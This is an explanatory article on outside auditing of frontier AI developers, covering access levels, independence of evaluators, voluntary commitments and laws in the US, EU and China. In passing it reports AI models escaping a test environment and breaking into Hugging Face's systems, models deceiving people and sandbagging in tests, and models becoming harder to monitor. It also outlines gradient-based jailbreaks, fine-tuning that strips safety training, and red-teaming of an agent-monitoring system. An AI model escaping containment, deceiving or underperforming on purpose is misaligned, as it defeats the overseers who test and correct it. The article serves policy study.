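# Auditing access to frontier AI models: who gets it, and what it is for

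## What auditing an AI developer means

An audit of an AI developer is an outside check on a company that builds AI models. The auditor examines the company's claims about the safety and security of its models, and how it tests, guards and uses them internally. Accountants check company finances in a similar way, and inspectors check aircraft and food. AI auditing is still new, and most of the debate about it concerns access, because auditors can check only what the developer lets them see.

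### A model and the company around it

A model is a program that turns an input (a question, a document, an instruction to carry out a task) into an output. Its developer shapes its behaviour through training rather than writing it line by line. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. The final weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

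Safeguards are measures meant to keep a model from causing harm. Developers build some of them into the model's weights by training it to refuse certain requests. Others surround the model, including filters that screen inputs and outputs, limits on the tools it can use, and staff who watch for abusive accounts. Outside users encounter all these safeguards together, whether they use a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send inputs and collect outputs. As a result, they often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter, and they learn little from a harmless answer about what the model would do with the filters off.

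Outsiders cannot directly inspect most of the strongest AI models, because the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. Some developers publish their weights, but the training data, the internal test results and the staff who know the history remain inside the company. Anyone who wants to see more than a customer sees has to ask the developer, and access, when granted, usually comes through an individually negotiated contract. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, list trade secrets and private data among developers' reasons to refuse, and note that people can use even an ordinary API to extract training data or to copy a model's abilities into a rival model.

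The developer can also control what the outsider says afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Both had publicly endorsed editorial independence for reviewers, but Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that both sought significant control over what the reviewers could publish. Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

### Transparency, evaluation, audit, accountability

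Transparency means publishing information that anyone can read. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, whoever runs it. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against a standard, using non-public information. Accountability is an arrangement in which a developer must answer for its conduct and can face consequences. (Other writers draw the lines elsewhere. Goyal and colleagues, for instance, use "audit" for nearly any systematic test by an outsider.)

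Any of these can exist without the others. A developer can publish a long account of its safety rules without any testing being done. It can test a model for weeks and share the results only with managers. An auditor can review confidential records and report only to the board, which can then ignore the report. Courts can hold a developer liable for harm even if no auditor has ever examined it, and lawsuits over harms from chatbots are already under way.

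Confusing the four makes it easy to give credit for the wrong thing. Published test results are a form of both transparency and evaluation, but Abdu and Jacobs (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, observe that the companies that build and sell AI are also key players in designing its evaluations, which then serve as both marketing and governance. Audits carry a similar danger. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, a company could pass a narrow check and then use the certificate to defend itself when something outside the check goes wrong.

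An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how these concepts differ in practice. OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers worked through seven questions settled in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. The inquiry gave outsiders real inside access and produced a public report, but it did not audit OpenAI's practices against a standard. The incident also did not lead to accountability through SB 53, California's frontier AI law, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident was too narrow for the reporting duty to apply.

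Legislators have begun to use the words differently too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares two texts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to ensuring that independent external evaluators test their models. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. A developer could meet this European requirement without an outsider ever checking whether it follows its own procedures.

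### One definition, taken apart

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition. It defines an audit as "rigorous third-party verification" of a frontier developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep and secure access to non-public information.

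This definition comes from an advocate: the lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI, a nonprofit that exists to promote such audits. Brundage discloses in *The Launch of AVERI* that the nonprofit's funders include an AI insurance company and some current and former employees of frontier developers. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes a smaller role for outsiders, who may help confirm a company's safety claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise, "where appropriate". The phrase doesn't specify who judges what is appropriate, but at present the developer mostly does.

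"Third party" is probably the hardest part of the definition. The auditor has to come from outside the company and have no stake in the result. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a network of evaluation organisations, sets a minimum: frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard". Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the forum, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs at the developer, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard has no remedy for an evaluator who softens a report in the hope of being invited back.

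Better disclosure rules could close the gaps about jobs, but they wouldn't remove the hope of another invitation, which lasts as long as the developer does the inviting. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims currently rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. Governments test some models as well, so "entirely" is too strong, but the description fits the private side of the field.

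"Verification" means confirming that a specific statement is true, for example that a training run used a stated amount of computing power. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to three questions: what is the claim, what was tested, and do the two match? Its example is GPQA, a respected science benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). A high score shows that a model can answer questions of that kind, but people cite it as evidence for much broader claims about reasoning.

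Verification only works, though, if the developer has made claims to verify. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that says only that it thought about safety before releasing a system, a claim that may be true and still be worthless.

The "relevant standards" for an audit can be the developer's own published policies, the law, or industry best practice, including practice that nobody has formally written down. The choice matters because a company audited against its own policy can pass by having a lax one, and best practice in a field this new is partly a matter of opinion.

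"Non-public information" covers the inside of the model, as well as training records, logs, board minutes and interviews with staff. Researchers describe access to the model as black-box, grey-box or white-box, in increasing order of depth. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation because a model can do damage without ever reaching a customer. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, testing the public product would not have shown how OpenAI contained its models during internal tests. The same clause includes the word "secure" to protect the developer, since an auditor who leaks weights or trade secrets creates a new risk.

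Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, by this definition, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Partial versions do exist. Brundage and colleagues counted one review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves. METR went further in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that Charnock and colleagues say were previously unknown.

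### Four cases

Plenty of activities resemble an audit. Four common ones fare as follows.

| Case | Third party? | Verifies claims? | Relevant standard? | Non-public information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own published safety report | No | No | Sometimes | The writers have it; readers get a selection |
| Contractor's paid testing under a nondisclosure agreement | Depends on ownership, other business and pay | Only if the contract covers a claim | Often missing | Usually |
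| Journalist's tests of a public chatbot | Yes | Some claims | Sometimes, such as the developer's published rules | No |
| Classified government benchmark | Independent of the developer, not of the government | Usually not | A secret one | Perhaps an unreleased model; little about the company |

A developer's safety report, often called a system card, combines transparency with evaluation, but someone else still has to verify its claims. Good reporting rules make that easier. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard developed with 23 experts, sets out what developers should disclose about tests for dangerous chemical and biological abilities, so that outsiders can judge whether a report gives enough detail. Even a report that fully meets such a standard is still the company's account of itself.

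A paid contractor may or may not count as an auditor. Payment alone does not disqualify one, since companies pay the accounting firms that audit them. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. That access easily meets the non-public information clause. It is less clear that Accenture meets the independence clause, because Anthropic is paying it and it also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself considers this arrangement inferior to pooled or government funding. Anthropic also concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded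 evaluators should see or how they should report.

The nondisclosure agreement breaks none of the definition's four clauses. A contractor could verify every claim against a good standard, with full access, and then tell nobody outside the company. The definition by itself would allow such an audit, even though it is worth about as much as no audit to everyone outside the company. Elsewhere in their proposal, Brundage and colleagues call for at least a summary or redacted report for the public.

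A journalist testing a chatbot, by contrast, is clearly independent and free to publish but has no inside access. The journalist can still refute some claims. If a developer says its chatbot will not give certain advice, getting that advice once disproves the claim. But the journalist cannot confirm that a safeguard works in general or find out why it failed. Under a broader definition, the journalist would still count as an auditor. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), for example, uses the word "audit" for an investigation by the newsroom ProPublica of an algorithm that predicts reoffending. The disagreement is only about a label, but readers who see "audit" in a headline should ask which kind it was.

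The secret information in a classified benchmark, such as the one behind a US threshold for cyber capability, belongs to the tester, while the definition of auditing concerns non-public information about the developer. Such a benchmark also measures what a model can do, not whether the company protects the model or keeps its promises. Outsiders cannot judge whether the standard is sensible. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages of government records on the US framework for testing frontier models, which disclosed very little of it.

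Governments also have their own interests, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence. The US government's main civilian testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the same article, CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

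### Who asks for access

- Independent evaluators, such as METR, want to test models and safeguards in depth and publish what they find.
- Academics want access that is stable and cheap enough for other researchers to repeat their work.
- Government testing institutes, such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, want to measure dangerous abilities, preferably before release.
- Regulators want to know whether a developer is obeying the law.
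- Courts, and the people who sue, want evidence of what a developer knew and did.
- Buyers, and the insurers behind them, want grounds for trusting a product before they sign.
- Intelligence agencies, such as the US National Security Agency, want to know what a model can do in the hands of an adversary, and possibly in their own.

Much of the difficulty arises because the same access can serve several of these groups. A test of how well a model finds software flaws is useful to a developer who wants to add a safeguard, a bank deciding whether to buy the model, and an agency that wants to exploit the flaws. Assessing any grant of access therefore requires asking who receives it, how deep it goes, and what the recipient may do with it.

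## The demands made of developers and what the law requires

The case for outside audits of AI developers comes down to a short argument:

1. People outside the company bear much of the harm when a frontier model goes wrong.
2. The company has reasons to understate the risk.
3. What it publishes leaves out details that anyone judging the risk would need.
4. Someone independent therefore has to see those details.

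Brundage and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument. Each step has critics, and current laws reflect some steps more than others.

### The argument, step by step

Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI contained the models that broke into its systems in the summer of 2026. In such cases the developer bears only part of the harm. This weakens the usual objection to building policy on them, which is that lawsuits, lost customers and angry regulators already give the developer reason to be careful, so an audit only adds expense. Brundage and colleagues point to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which set back a whole industry, including companies with better safety records. A large enough disaster could also cost more than the responsible company can pay. And lawsuits come after the harm and depend on evidence held inside the company.

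Developers have reasons to understate risk, because the people who decide whether a model is safe enough work for a business that wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Developers do publish a good deal that embarrasses them, including tests in which their own models deceive people. This is decent evidence of good faith, since a company bent on hiding risk would presumably publish less, but readers still can't tell what share of the bad news they are getting. Even a well-meaning developer will be tempted to say less if candid reports bring bad press and careless rivals can make the same safety claims for less money.

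Developers should publish much of the information that is now missing, because everyone could then read it without relying on an auditor who might flatter the client. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' safety reports often omit how a test was run and sometimes don't name the outside evaluators, and publishing either would endanger nobody. Publishing other details, such as ways around a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, could be dangerous. METR once read the unredacted version of an Anthropic safety document and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable, a check that more publishing could not have replaced.

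The last step, that the reader of those details must be independent, attracts the most criticism, mainly because audited companies usually pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Frontier AI auditors would also have only a few large potential clients.

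Experimental evidence supports a different arrangement. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in which some plants were instead randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that others might re-measure the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than the safety of an AI model. Still, random assignment and pooled fees don't depend on the science of AI.

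Brundage and colleagues list pools run by regulators, industry levies and payment by insurers as alternative ways to pay for audits, but they don't recommend any of them yet because there is little evidence. Changing who pays would not remove an evaluator's temptation to soften a report in order to be invited back. Only a right of access that the developer can't withdraw would do that.

Some critics expect audits to become box-ticking, in which the auditor confirms that documents exist without checking whether the safeguards work. Financial auditing still has this problem after a century of practice. Brundage and colleagues would borrow from penetration testing, where hired attackers look for any way into a computer system without being limited to a checklist. They would also let auditors choose their own measures. This probably helps, though it makes audits harder to compare and gives the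 company more to argue about.

A more troubling objection is that the tests are too immature to certify anything. Models may have seen a benchmark's answers during training, and a test may not measure the ability it is named after. Even a highly independent auditor gets weak results from weak tests, and the public may take the report as a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors should grade their confidence, and that findings should lapse when the model changes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that some of the weakness comes from poor access, because an evaluator with a few days and a heavily guarded model will miss abilities that a better-equipped one would find.

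Neither reply is a reason to trust a test that finds no faults. But testers need much less scientific understanding to find a fault than to prove there are none. The British and American testing institutes have found problems before release that developers then fixed. So although the tests are too immature for certificates to be trusted, that is a poor reason to deny testers access.

### What became of the promises

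Governments first sought access through voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight such commitments to the White House. They promised to conduct internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available. They did not specify who the outside testers would be, what they would see, or whether they could publish their findings.

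*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies on public evidence. The average score was a little over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero meant that the researchers found no public sign of compliance. Outsiders could not tell whether those companies had poor security or had good security that they never described.

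President Biden's Executive Order 14110 made part of the promise compulsory in October 2023 by requiring developers of the largest models to report red-team results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to set out which risks would be intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. The commitments included outside evaluation only "as appropriate". In 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had published such a framework. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the pledge after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and described the model's safety tests only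 weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and no body was responsible for settling the dispute.

### What the law compels

The law can require a developer to publish documents, admit outside evaluators, or answer to a regulator. Publishing gives everyone the same documents, written by the company. Outside evaluators can produce their own findings. A regulator can question the company and punish it for refusing to answer, though the public may never learn the answers.

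| Rules | Who gains access | To what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The public; the state's emergency services office | Safety framework and model reports; incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety framework; incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
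| EU code of practice | Independent evaluators; the EU's AI Office | The model, sometimes including its internals; documentation | None of its own |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, the model, source code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China, generative AI measures | The internet regulator | Filings, test results, explanations of data and algorithms | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service; fines under other laws |

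### Publishing: California, New York and the Transparency Index

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned the main Seoul promise into law. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Their report on each new model must also state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none can apparently comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

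Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe the kind of redaction and keep the full text for five years. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, normally within 15 days, but has no right to test a model or enter a company's premises. The attorney general can therefore sue a developer that falsely claims to follow its framework, but has no inspector to find out that the claim is false. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and they may be the state's best source of information. The maximum penalty for each violation is no more than 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue.

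Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's law. The version that legislators first passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version drops the ban and cuts the fines by 90%. It sets a tighter reporting deadline than California's law, requiring developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. It also creates an office to oversee developers. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Unlike Illinois's SB 315, neither New York's law nor California's requires an outside audit.

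The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies publish when left mostly to themselves. It scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering what went into a model (data, labour, computing power), the model itself, and how people use it after release. Companies can submit their own reports and contest their scores.

In the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, 13 companies averaged about 41 points, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, followed by Writer at 72 and AI21 Labs at 66. Anthropic had 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. This edition used more demanding indicators and added new companies, so the fall overstates any change in behaviour. The differences between companies are more informative. The three leaders sell mainly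 to businesses, whose buyers ask questions, and none makes the most capable models. The index scores disclosure, so a company can earn the point for describing a risk assessment even if the assessment was poor.

### Admitting outsiders: the EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of serious harm across Europe. The code of practice sets out one way to do so. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can more easily prove that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a strong incentive. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not.

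The duty to admit evaluators narrowed during drafting. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* describes a first draft that called for independent expert testing before the release of any model with systemic risk. A think tank called interface wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only for a developer that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. The final text requires outside assessment by default and includes a similar exemption. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), it also exempts a signatory whose model is already proven comparably safe.

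Both exemptions could cover many cases, because the developer makes the first judgement of whether its new model resembles an older, safe one, and because qualified evaluators are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier models. The argument for the exemptions is that a duty nobody can fulfil would delay harmless updates or push developers to hire whoever was available.

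Where the duty applies, the code guarantees only "appropriate" access. Its glossary defines the word broadly, as whatever is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice, and they propose a reading that ranges from ordinary querying to full access to the model's internals. Appendix 3.4 of the code describes generous access, which may include activations (the numbers inside a model as it works), gradients (how its output would shift if its weights changed), the raw scores behind each word, the model's written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The appendix also suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out shortly after the code did.

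The code's Safety and Security chapter defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The definition doesn't forbid payment or set a threshold at which a fee creates dependence. Under the chapter's safe harbour, signatories promise not to retaliate against approved evaluators for their tests or for publishing the results, provided that the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and the disclosure of vulnerabilities. This partly addresses the worry that evaluators will soften their reports, although a developer can still decline to invite the same evaluator again.

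### Answering to an authority: Brussels and Beijing

The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Article 91 lets it demand the documents that developers must keep, and any further information it needs to judge compliance. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model directly if that information is insufficient or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office can do this through an API or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and because it chooses them, they don't need the developer's goodwill. Article 92 doesn't require anyone to publish the findings.

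Article 101 allows the same maximum fine for refusing access as for breaking the rules. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover for a refusal, but the consolidated text contains no such limit. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

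In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where those fail. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright among the subjects of the requests.

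Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office then questioned both companies about the summer's break-ins, after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, what the companies had changed, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The same newsletter describes an open letter urging the European Council to ensure full enforcement, in which the Commission's questions could lead to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves.

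It is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether it applies to models that escape from a test environment, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts are asking how far the powers extend. The best argument against coverage is that the Act mainly regulates models on the European market, and a model being tested internally may not be on any market. However, signatories of the code promised to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", with five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and it would be odd if a regulator could receive such a report but not ask about it.

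A shortage of staff may limit the Commission more than the law does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation by the policy group Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

China's regulator gets involved earlier. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice the company needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launching a public chatbot. It submits its own assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, and officials try the model themselves. During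 an inspection the company must explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works, and provide technical help.

Most of the tests concern content. A national standard calls for a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The first category of prohibited material is content that violates "core socialist values". China therefore has the kind of official check that advocates of audits elsewhere want, one that can stop a model's release, but uses it largely for censorship. The measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would not cover a break-in by a model still being tested internally.

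### The proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal law that gives outsiders a right of access to frontier models, and the early-access scheme under Executive Order 14409 is formally voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals in Congress that would change this. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

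Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to judge danger without a fixed rule. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The burden would fall on the company, which couldn't sell the model until the government was satisfied. The government would also be partly answerable for the models it approved, and its decisions would rest on the same immature tests that worry critics of audits.

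The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest on access. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as American bank regulators station examiners at the largest banks. This would address several objections to private audits. The company would not choose the evaluators and could not decline to invite them back. Evaluators could also watch how the company uses models internally, which is where the 2026 break-ins began. As in banking, however, inspectors who spend years beside the people they inspect can come to share their views. The government is also an interested party, since its own agencies want to use these models.

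The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

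## The kinds of access and what each can show

Access to a model can mean very different things. One team may question an unreleased model for four days while another spends two months with the model's weights, training records and engineers, and both can truthfully say they tested it before release. The EU's code of practice provides for "appropriate" access for evaluators, and a law that placed government evaluators inside AI companies would still have to specify what they could examine.

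Charnock and colleagues describe auditing arrangements along three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time. A developer can provide a lot of one and little of another. Extensive training records are of little use to a team without time to read them. Deeper access to the model can partly make up for a short visit, because some of the methods it allows need fewer tests to reach the same confidence. But more information doesn't always make up for limited access. A backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave) is very hard to find from outside the model, even for an evaluator who has the entire training set.

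The terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box", which describe how much access an auditor has to a model, come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applied them to AI audits and added "outside-the-box" for access to documents and other context. It also made the original case that auditors need to do more than ask a model questions. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading closed models had until then involved little more than that.

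### Asking questions

An auditor with black-box access sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. The auditor can, for example, run benchmarks, pose as a criminal who wants advice, give the model a simulated office job and watch what it does, or use software to generate thousands of prompts that might get past its safeguards.

An auditor who can only query a model, like a journalist testing a chatbot, can disprove a claim that it is safe by finding one harmful output, but even ten thousand harmless outputs wouldn't prove the claim. There are far too many possible inputs to try, and Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee that a fault is absent without further assumptions. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

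An auditor's black-box access can go well beyond a customer's. Charnock and colleagues include in it access to checkpoints (copies of the model saved at various points in its training), models with reduced safeguards and the chain of thought, as well as the ability to switch off filters.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model could help someone make a virus more dangerous, and the public version refuses to discuss it. The refusal shows that the safeguards worked against that prompt, but not what the model knows. A version with reduced safeguards will try to answer, so the auditor can use it to estimate how much harm would be possible if someone got past the safeguards or stole the weights. To learn how hard the safeguards are to get past, the auditor also has to attack the public version. A developer that publishes only the results for the public version makes the model look less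 dangerous than it would be after a successful attack.

The chain of thought helps to explain a low score. A model that fails a test of hacking skill may lack the skill, may have refused, or may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The chain of thought sometimes shows which of these happened. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in AI deception, says in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that it also provides some evidence that a deceptive act was deliberate. But the reasoning a model writes down is not a complete record of how it reached its answer. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match the process that produced them.

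### Looking inside

With grey-box access, the auditor sees part of what happens between input and output, often the word probabilities. A model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, but a customer sees only the word it picks. An auditor who sees the probabilities might notice that the first word of a harmful answer was almost as likely as the first word of a refusal. The auditor can then estimate how often the model would give the harmful answer from a few queries instead of thousands. This works best for short answers, because no single probability captures misbehaviour that builds up over hundreds of steps in a long task.

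White-box access lets the auditor see everything inside the model and change it. Gradients, for instance, make attacks far more efficient because the auditor can calculate which change to a prompt would push the model furthest towards a harmful answer, while a black-box tester has to guess. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that no human would think of typing. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the gradients of an open model, then found that the attacks also worked on the closed ones. Auditors can also alter the activations directly, which can expose a fault even if nobody has guessed the words that would trigger it.

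Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of new examples, tests whether the developer removed a dangerous ability or only trained the model not to show it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. This result matters most for a model whose weights might leak or whose developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

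Inspecting a model's internals can, in principle, support a stronger kind of conclusion than any test of its outputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to check that a model doesn't pander to users' politics. An auditor who can only test outputs has to compare the answers given to self-described conservatives and liberals, and may not try enough topics. With access to the internals, the auditor can also train a probe, a simple program that looks for a pattern in the activations, to guess which kind of user the model is talking to. If the probe fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander, though the probe may just be too simple to find it. If the probe succeeds, which seems likelier with a capable model, the auditor has learned only that the model has information about the user's politics, and still has to find out whether this affects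 the answers.

The argument for settling for less access is that models harm people through what they do, which shows in their outputs. Google made a version of this argument to the EU in 2021, saying there would always be better ways, such as testing inputs and outputs, to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Part of the argument does apply to white-box tests, because an auditor who rewrites a model's activations may find a failure that no real user could cause. Such a finding is best read as a measure of the model's safety margin. People deciding whether to release a model often want to know that margin, since attackers will keep trying new prompts for as long as the model is available.

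Writers disagree about the boundaries between these categories. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues classify it as white-box. Charnock and colleagues treat the chain of thought as black-box, but the glossary of Brundage and colleagues lists it as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues also include training data in white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues group it with documents as "outside-the-box" access. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any procedure on the model through an interface but can't copy the weights, which reduces the risk of theft. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor received, because a reader can't tell from the term "white-box access" alone whether the auditor saw any documents.

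### Records and people

Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, internal test results, incident records and conversations with staff. Auditors use it partly to plan better tests. If the developer has already thoroughly tested whether a model can help with chemical weapons, an outside team with three weeks can test something else.

Auditors can use training data and company records to answer questions that they can't answer by examining the model. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. Access to the data can also show whether a benchmark's questions were in the training set. Decision logs and interviews can show whether managers followed the company's own release policy and whether an executive overruled the safety team.

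How much a developer's account of its internal tests proves depends on how detailed it is. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of disclosure. At the lowest, the developer gives only an assurance, as when OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. An auditor who receives only this is mostly passing on the developer's word. The next level includes the methods, sample sizes and margins of error. At the highest, the auditor gets full reports and transcripts, and can check whether a poor result came from a weak model or a weak test. Even these records can be selective, so auditors have reason to get access to the model as well and rerun a sample of the tests.

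### What five days can miss

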